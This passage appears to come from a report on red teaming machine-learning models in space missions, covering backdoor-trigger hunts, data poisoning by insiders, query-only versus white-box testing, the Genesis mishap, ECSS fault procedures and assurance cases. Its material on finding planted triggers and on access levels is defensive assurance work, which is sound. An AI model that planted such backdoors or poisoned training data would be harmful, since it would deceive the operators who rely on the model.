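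SABER is still at an early stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. Outsiders may never see the full results, because participants in the exercises need a security clearance and DARPA has to approve publications. The red team will share its findings with the defenders, but improving their systems is outside the programme's scope.

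### An open crowd

Crowdsourced red teaming costs far less. The Trojan Horse Hunt attracted 230 active participants from more than 40 countries with prizes totalling $1,000, about a four-thousandth of Kitware's contract. That total excludes the organisers' time, which must have cost much more.

The winner gives his affiliation as Swisscom, a telecommunications company, and the runners-up were at an engineering institute. Finding the triggers evidently didn't require expertise in spacecraft, partly because the organisers' hints had reframed the problem.

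The crowd could find patterns that made a model behave strangely, but it couldn't judge whether a pattern was an attack or a new manoeuvre. It also couldn't examine the archive or the people who handled it. An operator can use a crowd only for models and data it is willing to publish, which rules out most military satellites.

Competition entrants also have no duty to explain their methods. Kotowski and colleagues obtained details of the methods used by only seven of the top 14 teams, and the teams in third and fourth place published nothing. An operator that needs to reproduce the results should make a full explanation of the method a condition of the prize.

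### The red team that missed the Genesis fault

NASA's Genesis probe collected solar wind particles and sent them back to Earth in a capsule, which crashed in Utah on 8 September 2004 after its parachutes failed to open. According to NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report*, the design had the deceleration sensors the wrong way round, so they couldn't detect the capsule slowing down in the atmosphere and trigger the parachutes. This is a well-documented example of a red team missing a serious fault, although no machine learning model was being tested.

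The engineers had planned to use a centrifuge to check which way the sensors faced. They dropped that test and instead compared the drawings with those of an earlier probe, Stardust. An electrical engineer with little experience of mechanical drawings made the comparison and got it wrong. Another test checked the sensors' electrical continuity, which doesn't depend on their direction. The managers were notified of the change only by one line on a slide, and nobody later remembered discussing it.

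A red team carried out a flaw search in June 2000, 14 months before launch. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, limited the search to three days to avoid delaying the project. The reviewers of the capsule's electronics specialised in power systems. They didn't check the design or how the engineers had verified it, because they thought a design inherited from Stardust was unlikely to be wrong.

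In October a second group took over responsibility for the parachutes' deployment, but it focused almost entirely on aerodynamics. It recommended reviewing the deployment system with the avionics specialists. Nobody did, because the red team's procedures didn't require anyone to carry out its recommendations.

The red team could have found the fault without touching the spacecraft, by asking which test showed that the sensors faced the right way and continuing to ask until somebody produced the results. NASA's board thought that a red team with enough time might have discovered the error.

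### How access changes the result

With a model's weights, a tester can calculate how every input affects the output in one pass. The telemetry models in the Trojan Horse Hunt have 1,200 inputs (400 time steps in three channels). A tester limited to queries could estimate the same effects by changing each input in turn, which takes 1,201 queries, including one for the unchanged input. If a search has to repeat this 600 times and the operator allows 1,000 queries a day, it will take nearly two years.

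Some search methods need fewer queries. Many teams copied a notebook that used an evolutionary search, which needs only the models' outputs. That search did much worse than the winner's method, which also used gradients. The two methods differed in other ways too, so gradients may explain only part of the gap.

A tester with access to the training data can look for gaps, duplicates and wrong labels, and can also train a second model from the same data and code. If both models react to a strange pattern in the same way, the cause is probably in the data or the code. If only the delivered model reacts, somebody may have altered its weights directly, although the tester should train several copies to rule out chance.

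In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, the model runs on the flight computer, or a copy of it, while a simulator supplies the inputs. This can reveal slow responses, rounding errors and memory faults that don't occur on a workstation. It also lets testers take risks, as when the Thales team rehearsed on an identical copy of OPS-SAT at ESA's control centre before working on the one in orbit. But a hardware test can reveal only the faults it exercises. The continuity test on Genesis, for example, would have passed however many times the engineers repeated it.

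Testers who can only send queries have the access a real attacker is more likely to have, so their successful attacks are the most convincing. They also see so little of the model that their failed attacks are the least reassuring. A red team could therefore start with queries only, add the weights and data later, and record the level of access at which it first found each flaw. It has to work in this order because testers who have seen the weights can't forget them.

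### Why the training data may be missing

Kotowski and colleagues give four reasons why an auditor may have to check a retrained model without its new training data. The auditor may not have permission to see the data, or a subcontractor may have trained the model. In *federated learning*, several organisations each train on their own data and share only the resulting changes to the model, so no single organisation has the whole dataset. A spacecraft may also train a model on board, using readings that it never sends to the ground.

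These gaps matter because the people who hold the data may themselves be a threat. Shigol and colleagues include contractors and supply-chain staff among the insiders who could tamper with retraining. An operator could use the contract to require the subcontractor to provide access to the data, or at least to allow inspection of the data on its premises.

When a model is trained on board, the spacecraft could send down a random sample of the training data. If 1% of the training examples contain a trigger, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor still has to recognise the trigger, and Kotowski and colleagues warn that triggers are usually hard to spot by eye or with simple statistics. So the sample can only supplement a search of the model.

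### The dispute over independence

After Genesis, NASA's board recommended that projects not routinely depend on separate red teams to review designs and verification. It argued that red teams need more time to understand a project than they usually get, and that "their impact is typically small or negative". It preferred standing review teams that follow a project from beginning to end.

This is an argument against outside reviewers who arrive late and are rushed. The standing teams would also be independent, so it doesn't support letting developers check their own work. The board criticised JPL for relying almost totally on Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft. It wanted NASA and JPL to assign their own engineers to follow contractors' work, partly because contractors think decisions through more carefully when they have to defend them.

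The board may also have judged red teams too harshly. Mishap boards investigate missions that went wrong, so they see the red teams that missed something and not the ones that prevented a crash. The US Navy's long-running submarine team suggests that a red team can last long enough to learn its subject.

Outsiders have less reason to stop early, which is the best argument for using them. Genesis had a fixed budget, and NASA could have cancelled it for overspending. Engineers in that position have to spend money and time on any flaw they find. But outsiders lose much of this advantage if the project controls their schedule, as the three-day review showed.

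A red team that is paid independently can also still share the developers' assumptions. Suppose the developers have a 60% chance of finding a flaw and an outside team has a 40% chance. If their chances are independent, both will miss it 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). If the outsiders find only what the developers would have found anyway, the flaw will get through 40% of the time. On Genesis, much of the project's leadership and the red team believed that an inherited design needed less checking. People testing a satellite model could make the same mistake about a popular foundation model.

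A mixed team is probably the best compromise. The developers' engineers would explain the physics and the data, while people outside the project would choose the tests and decide when to stop.

### The people a space model needs

A red team for a space model needs people who understand remote sensing, machine learning, security and operations. The remote sensing specialist knows which images a camera could produce. Such a specialist could have warned Islam's team that its smallest trigger was too fine for one of the bands to record. For a telemetry model, a spacecraft engineer would replace this specialist. The machine learning engineer runs the searches, and the security specialist works out how an attacker would reach the archive, the radio link or the onboard computer. The operator knows which errors would change what the controllers do, and might recognise that a suspicious pattern is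 a routine manoeuvre.

One person can cover two of these subjects, but the team has to cover all of them. The Genesis mission lacked that coverage when an electrical engineer checked mechanical drawings and power specialists reviewed a parachute system.

Dividing the work by subject can leave gaps too. Several Genesis engineers might have been responsible for the deceleration sensors, but each thought the job was somebody else's. NASA's board suggested making one engineer responsible for each phase of a mission, such as entry into the atmosphere. A red team could similarly have one tester follow an image from the detector to the decision somebody makes with it.

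### Before launch and after each update

Engineers could easily have turned the Genesis sensors round before launch but had no way to reach them afterwards. NASA's board wanted reviewers involved from the start of a project, because a team that arrives late has to learn the design while criticising it.

A retrained model needs testing again because it is, in effect, an inherited design, which people tend to trust because its predecessor worked. NASA's board recommended reviewing inherited hardware and software as thoroughly as new designs, with tests aimed at whatever has changed. Retraining may change every parameter of a neural network. The organisers of the Trojan Horse Hunt let all 12.7 million of their model's parameters change when they retrained it, so an auditor couldn't treat any part as already tested.

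Repeating the whole exercise for every monthly update would take the red team 84 days a year for one model, if each exercise lasts a week, which is the minimum for SABER's. A more practical plan is to hold a full exercise before launch and after any major change, such as a new subcontractor, a new camera setting or a new phase of the mission. For routine updates, engineers could rerun every test that an earlier version failed, search for triggers automatically and compare the new model with the old one. If any check gives an odd result, the red team can examine the update before the operators use it.

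## How findings are reported and used in an assurance case

A red team's findings make a mission safer only if somebody acts on them. On Genesis, reviewers recommended another check of the parachute system, but it wasn't done because no one was required to do it. Space projects already have a procedure for tracking faults until they are resolved, and it could handle findings about machine learning models too. Some engineers also build an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A finding can show that part of the argument is wrong.

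### What a finding records

A record of a finding should let an engineer who wasn't there reproduce the failure and let a manager decide what to do about it. The table shows a possible record for the narrow range of predictions that Zaigrajew and colleagues found in the soil model EAGLEEYES. Entries for fields their audit doesn't cover are suggestions.

| Field | Entry | Does the audit supply it? |
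|---|---|---|
| Model and data version | EAGLEEYES with 150 or 192 bands, with and without spatial features, on the HYPERVIEW data | Partly: a link to the code, but no revision number |
| Conditions | Fields with unusual soil, less than 5% of the data | Yes |
| Steps to reproduce | Run the model on the test fields and plot its predictions against the laboratory results | Partly: the method is clear, but not which fields were in the test set |
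| Observed output | About 90% of predictions within a narrow range | Partly: plots, but no figures for the ends of the range |
| Expected output | An error of less than one pH unit on every field | No |
| Access assumed | White-box, although the predictions alone reveal this flaw | Yes |
| Consequence for the mission | A farmer with very acidic soil gets an average estimate and leaves out lime | No |
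| Severity | Low, because an ordinary laboratory test can correct the estimate | No |
| Proposed fix | Retrain the model, or warn farmers if the images lack the information | No |
| Retest result | None yet | No |

The audit explains how the auditors found the flaw but leaves out most of what an operator would need to make a decision. The most important omission is the expected output, because without it nobody can tell whether a repaired model passes. The auditors' smaller models were not an attempt to repair this flaw.

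### From a finding to a decision

European space projects handle faults as *nonconformances*, which are failures to meet a project's requirements. ECSS's *Nonconformance control system* (2018) sets out the procedure:

1. The supplier's quality representative assesses the fault and makes sure that nobody uses the faulty item by mistake.
2. A review board, which includes at least that representative and an engineer, investigates the cause and classifies the fault as major or minor.
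3. The board decides what to do about a minor fault. A major one goes to a second board, which includes the customer.
4. The supplier carries out the decision, and the representative closes the report only after checking that the work is complete.

The report form in ECSS (2018) is much like the record above. It covers what people were doing when they noticed the fault, how they detected it and under what conditions. The description must be clear to people who weren't involved.

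A finding about a model may not count as a nonconformance. If the contract for a soil model specifies only an average error, a model that meets that requirement conforms even if it does very badly on acidic fields. The red team would then have to persuade the customer to add a requirement for unusual fields. This is another reason to agree on the expected output before testing.

The board has five possible decisions for a minor fault. They were written with hardware in mind, but each has a rough equivalent for a model:

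| Decision | Meaning | Possible equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Return to supplier | Send back a part that the project bought | Send the model back to the subcontractor that trained it |
| Use as is | The item is usable despite the fault | Keep the soil model and warn farmers about unusual fields |
| Rework | More work will make it meet every requirement | Retrain the model |
| Repair | It will do its job but still not meet the original specification | Add a safety cage that blocks dangerous outputs |
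| Scrap | It is beyond recovery | Reject the update and keep the previous version |

For a major fault, the customer may also grant a *waiver*, which is formal permission to accept a product that doesn't meet a requirement. Restricting a model's use, for example by ignoring its answers over snow, would often need a waiver.

### Rating severity without a failure rate

Engineers often rank risks by multiplying how likely a failure is by how much harm it would do. A red team usually can't do this, because it doesn't know how often the model will fail in use.

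ECSS avoids this problem by having the board classify faults according to the severity of their consequences, excluding effects on cost and schedule. If in doubt, the board must classify the fault as major. But two classes are too few to set priorities. Anything that could affect a technical requirement in the contract counts as major, so a wrong estimate of magnesium could get the same rating as a collision.

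A red team could borrow a finer scale from the categories space engineers use for software. Petrucci (2025), in *Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain*, puts life-threatening or mission-critical failures in category A, major damage to the mission or hardware in B, and recoverable problems or minor data corruption in C. A docking error that could cause a collision would be in category A, and the soil finding would be in C. The team should separately record what it knows about how often each failure occurs, so that readers can tell a severe but very rare failure from a common one.

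The team may not need the exact failure rate to decide whether a repair is worthwhile. Suppose that repairing a cloud filter costs €40,000 and that each clear image it wrongly discards is worth €200. The repair pays for itself if it saves 200 images. A satellite taking 1,000 images a day collects about 1.1 million in three years, so the repair breaks even if the filter wrongly discards about one image in 5,500. By the rule of three, a random sample of 16,500 images without a failure would show that the repair probably isn't worth the money.

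Deliberate attacks have no natural rate to compare with a break-even point, so the record of such an attack should state what access it needs and how much effort it took.

### Testing the repair

After repairing a fault, engineers rerun the recorded steps on every later version as a *regression test* to check that the fault hasn't returned. *Software Product Assurance for Autonomous On-Board Software (PASSIONS)* (PASSIONS Consortium, 2023), a study for ESA, warns that retraining can substantially change a system's behaviour. A retrained model may therefore fail a test that an earlier version passed, even if the training data that fixed the fault is unchanged.

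The retest needs new examples as well as the old ones. Engineers often repair a model by adding the images it got wrong to the training data, and it may get those images right only because it has memorised them. Engineers also have to repeat the ordinary performance test, because a cloud filter that has learned to keep snowy images may start keeping cloudy ones.

New examples of rare conditions are hard to find. Unusual fields make up less than 5% of the soil data, so the competition's 1,154 test fields include fewer than 58 of them for each soil property. Even if a retrained model made no serious errors on 58 unusual fields, its failure rate on such fields could still be about 5%.

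### How a finding changes an assurance case

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. The top claim might be that a cloud filter is good enough for a mission. Engineers divide it into smaller claims, such as "the training images cover all four seasons," until a document or a test result can support each one.

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning, has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The stages produce 34 documents and other pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied AMLAS to a car's emergency brake. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses a common definition of a *safety case* (an assurance case about safety), which limits the case to a given application in a given environment.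 Engineers may have to repeat stages if verification shows that the model fails under some conditions.

A finding can be a counterexample to a claim. If the claim is that a filter keeps every clear image of land, one discarded clear image of a snowy mountain disproves it. The engineers can then retrain the filter or narrow the claim to land without snow. The same finding doesn't disprove a claim that the filter keeps 99% of clear images. To challenge that claim, the team would have to measure how common snow is.

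Narrowing a claim fixes the argument but doesn't change the model, so someone has to make sure operators don't rely on the model outside the new limits. For snow, that could mean keeping every winter image of high mountains, regardless of the filter's output.

### An assurance case for wildfire detection

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to a planned group of eight small satellites that would look for fires in Oregon and send short text alerts to the ground. The team, from York and the Glasgow company Craft Prospect, derived three main requirements for the model from two hazards, missing a real fire and sending firefighters to a false one. The model had to detect 95% of fires, locate them to within 180 metres, and raise no more than 52 false alarms a month.

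People from another organisation collected the verification images, and the developers didn't know which ones contained fires. The model failed on every urban image, all of them from the Tokyo area, because it reported many fires that weren't there. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the model was unsuitable for urban areas and that the safety case should document this limit. Their original scope had included urban land, so the finding narrowed their claim.

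They may have been able to fix the flaw instead. They had noted earlier that their training data could label intense heat in cities as fire, which would teach a model to make the same error. Correcting the urban labels and retraining would test that explanation. This might be worth the effort because the alternative, excluding urban areas, removes the places where most people live and requires the operator to decide where a town ends and the forest begins.

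The model also failed on one image outside the cities, where it put the fire in the wrong place. Hawkins and colleagues couldn't explain why and were still investigating. Without knowing the cause, they couldn't narrow the claim to exclude the conditions that led to the failure.

A red team could have found other problems just by reading the case:

- The limit of 52 false alarms comes from FIRMS, a NASA fire alert service, which raises about that many per month across the whole United States. The new system would be allowed as many in Oregon alone.
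- The scope covers fires of at least 30 by 30 metres. The fires in the verification images were either less than 30 metres long or more than 100 metres long, so the independent check skipped the sizes in between, although the developers' own data included fires of various sizes.
- In the developers' own test, a false alarm counted only if the model wrongly marked more than 1% of an image tile. Each tile has 2,304 pixels, so a false fire of 23 pixels, or about 2 hectares, didn't count. The smallest real fire in scope would fill one pixel.

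The most serious problem is in the last test, where the team ran the model in a simulation of satellite passes over Oregon. They had no reliable record of which fires were burning during those passes, so people inspected the images and judged the model's answers by three sets of rules. The model made 921 detections.

| Rules for doubtful cases | Missed fires | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
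| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The model easily met the requirement to detect 95% of fires. Under the critical rules, its false alarm count of 96 was nearly twice the limit of 52, though Hawkins and colleagues write that it "marginally missed" the limit. They also say the 921 detections came from "the pass". The limit is for a month, but if they mean a single pass, the count covers only a few minutes, and a second similar pass in the same month would break the limit even under the moderate rules. The simulated pass may have covered unusually many fires, and several false detections might lead to only one alert. But as published, the case doesn't support its claim about false alarms.

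Hawkins and colleagues call their safety case the first fully developed one for a machine learning component, although *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* had appeared the year before. Their case is still unusually useful because they published enough detail for outsiders to check it.

### Aerosafe and European space standards

Petrucci, who works at the satellite builder Thales Alenia Space, criticises AMLAS because it "does not fully align" with the ECSS processes for verification, validation and review. European projects go through a series of formal reviews, at which the customer expects particular documents. A team that followed AMLAS separately might do good work but lack the evidence a review requires.

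His adaptation, Aerosafe, moves the AMLAS work on training, verification and deployment into those reviews. It also states a level of confidence for each part of the safety case. An independent team must verify and validate models in category A and B software. Category C requires only basic testing and documentation, so a soil model would probably get no independent check.

Category A also requires formal verification. The PASSIONS Consortium wanted it for highly critical systems too, but when it tried the available tools, it found that each worked only on certain kinds of model and that they weren't mature enough for industrial use. It therefore also required a safety cage. The tools may have improved since 2023, but a project that adopts Aerosafe should check that they can handle its model before promising a proof.

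Petrucci's slides from September 2025 describe no trial of Aerosafe on a mission, and the PASSIONS Consortium hadn't tried its method on real cases. Petrucci lists distribution shift and rare cases among the remaining problems. Both are good targets for a red team, whose findings could lower the stated confidence in a claim even when they don't disprove it.

### What the rules require

ECSS's *Security in space systems lifecycles* (ECSS-E-ST-80C, 2024) comes closest of any European rule to requiring red teaming. It requires independent testers to try to break into the system (penetration testing) during development, qualification and operation, and before the customer accepts it. It calls these testers a red team and requires them to imitate the mission's potential adversaries. The customer must agree on the scope, the scenarios and how independent the team is.

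The project then has to update its risk analysis with the team's findings. The customer or mission owner appoints a *risk owner*, who approves the plan for dealing with each risk. If the remaining risk is above the level the risk owner agreed to beforehand, the project needs a waiver that explains why that risk is acceptable.

Like other ECSS standards, this one applies to a project through its contract, and the customer can tailor it. The clauses on penetration testing don't mention machine learning, so a team could meet them by attacking the ground network without ever testing the model. The clauses also cover only *attack simulation*, so if a *flaw search* found a cloud filter discarding snow, that finding would have to go through the nonconformance procedure.

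The proposed EU Space Act could turn some testing into a legal duty. The law firm Heuking (2025) reports that the European Commission's original proposal calls for regular tests of operators' recovery plans, including penetration tests based on likely threats. But the Council of the EU's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026), a progress report from 8 May, shows that the Act was still under negotiation. According to Agence Europe's *Member states note progress on Space Act*, the EU's space commissioner hoped for an agreement in the second half of the year. No agreement seems to have followed, so operators have no duties under the Act yet.

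The Act may not apply directly to ESA, which is an international organisation and not part of the EU. Gleiss Lutz, another law firm, reports that the Council wants to remove such organisations from the Act's scope unless they reach an agreement with the EU.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on a document about red teaming AI, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. It will give guidance for any kind of AI system, including how to choose objectives and how to plan and carry out an exercise. The project was registered in April 2025, and the German standards body DIN's page about it, *Artificial intelligence*, still gives only a planned document number. The finished document will be guidance, so a customer would have to write it into a contract to make it binding.

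### Is it security theater?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming comes close to "security theater" (measures that reassure people without protecting them) when companies and regulators treat it as an answer to every risk. All six generative AI exercises they examined found harmful behaviour, but none led developers to withhold the model, and examples of the findings were published for only three. There was no standard for reporting repairs, so it was often hard to tell whether the developers had fixed the problems.

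Space procedures address some of this criticism. The customer has a say in the scope of security tests, and a nonconformance report stays open until someone has checked the repair. Feffer and colleagues also point out that internal teams may be reluctant to recommend stopping a release, while outside teams usually lack the power to stop one. An ECSS review board must decide by consensus, so its quality representative can refuse to accept a fault. The chairman then has to involve senior management.

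A project can seek a waiver instead of fixing the problem behind a finding. The security standard accepts cost and schedule as valid reasons for a waiver, often a temporary one, so a project that is late and over budget will always have grounds to request one. The risk owner has to approve the waiver and is responsible if the decision turns out badly.

A good procedure also doesn't guarantee good judgement. The wildfire team worked from written requirements, used outside testers and structured its argument carefully, yet it still treated 96 false alarms as a near miss. A red team should therefore look for flaws in the assurance case as well as the model, preferably before the customer reads it. Reading the case takes far less effort than running another round of tests.

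Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for anyone planning an exercise, including what level of risk is acceptable, who will make the repairs and how to check that the repairs worked. The soil audit addresses none of these three. No published example seems to follow a finding about a satellite model from the first report through a review board to a successful retest, so it is still unclear how well the space procedures work for machine learning.

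### Openness and secrecy

ESA limits its full catalogue of AI security risks to registered users from its member states, and PINEBERRY's public page doesn't explain why. The reason could be security, or that the member states paid for the work.

Keeping weaknesses secret makes more sense for satellites than for most software. A software company can often fix a weakness within weeks and then publish it, but a satellite may fly with the same weakness for ten years. ECSS requires projects to follow their security rules when they share risk assessments and waivers. If a red team finds the exact pattern that triggers a backdoor in a working satellite's model, it should not publish the pattern.

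The case for restricting a general catalogue is weaker. Attackers can already read about data poisoning and sensor spoofing in public papers and in MITRE ATLAS. The restriction also stops researchers elsewhere from correcting the catalogue or adding to it, and it may do little to stop a determined state from getting a copy, because so many people in the member states could register. If some entries describe weaknesses in real missions, ESA could withhold those and publish the rest.

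Secrecy also makes a red team's work harder to judge. Feffer and colleagues want reports to identify significant risks that the team knew about but didn't test, so that users can see whether the exercise covered their own needs. They also think that publishing the cost of an exercise would carry little risk and would help others plan theirs. Outsiders can help check the wildfire case, since anyone can compare its count of false alarms with its limit.

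Most flaw searches find little that needs to be kept secret. For example, nobody can use the soil model's narrow range to cause harm, and farmers need to know about it. If an attack still works, a team could publish the type and severity of the flaw and the access needed to exploit it, and give the full record to the operators. The team could then release the remaining details once the operators have repaired the model or the mission has ended.
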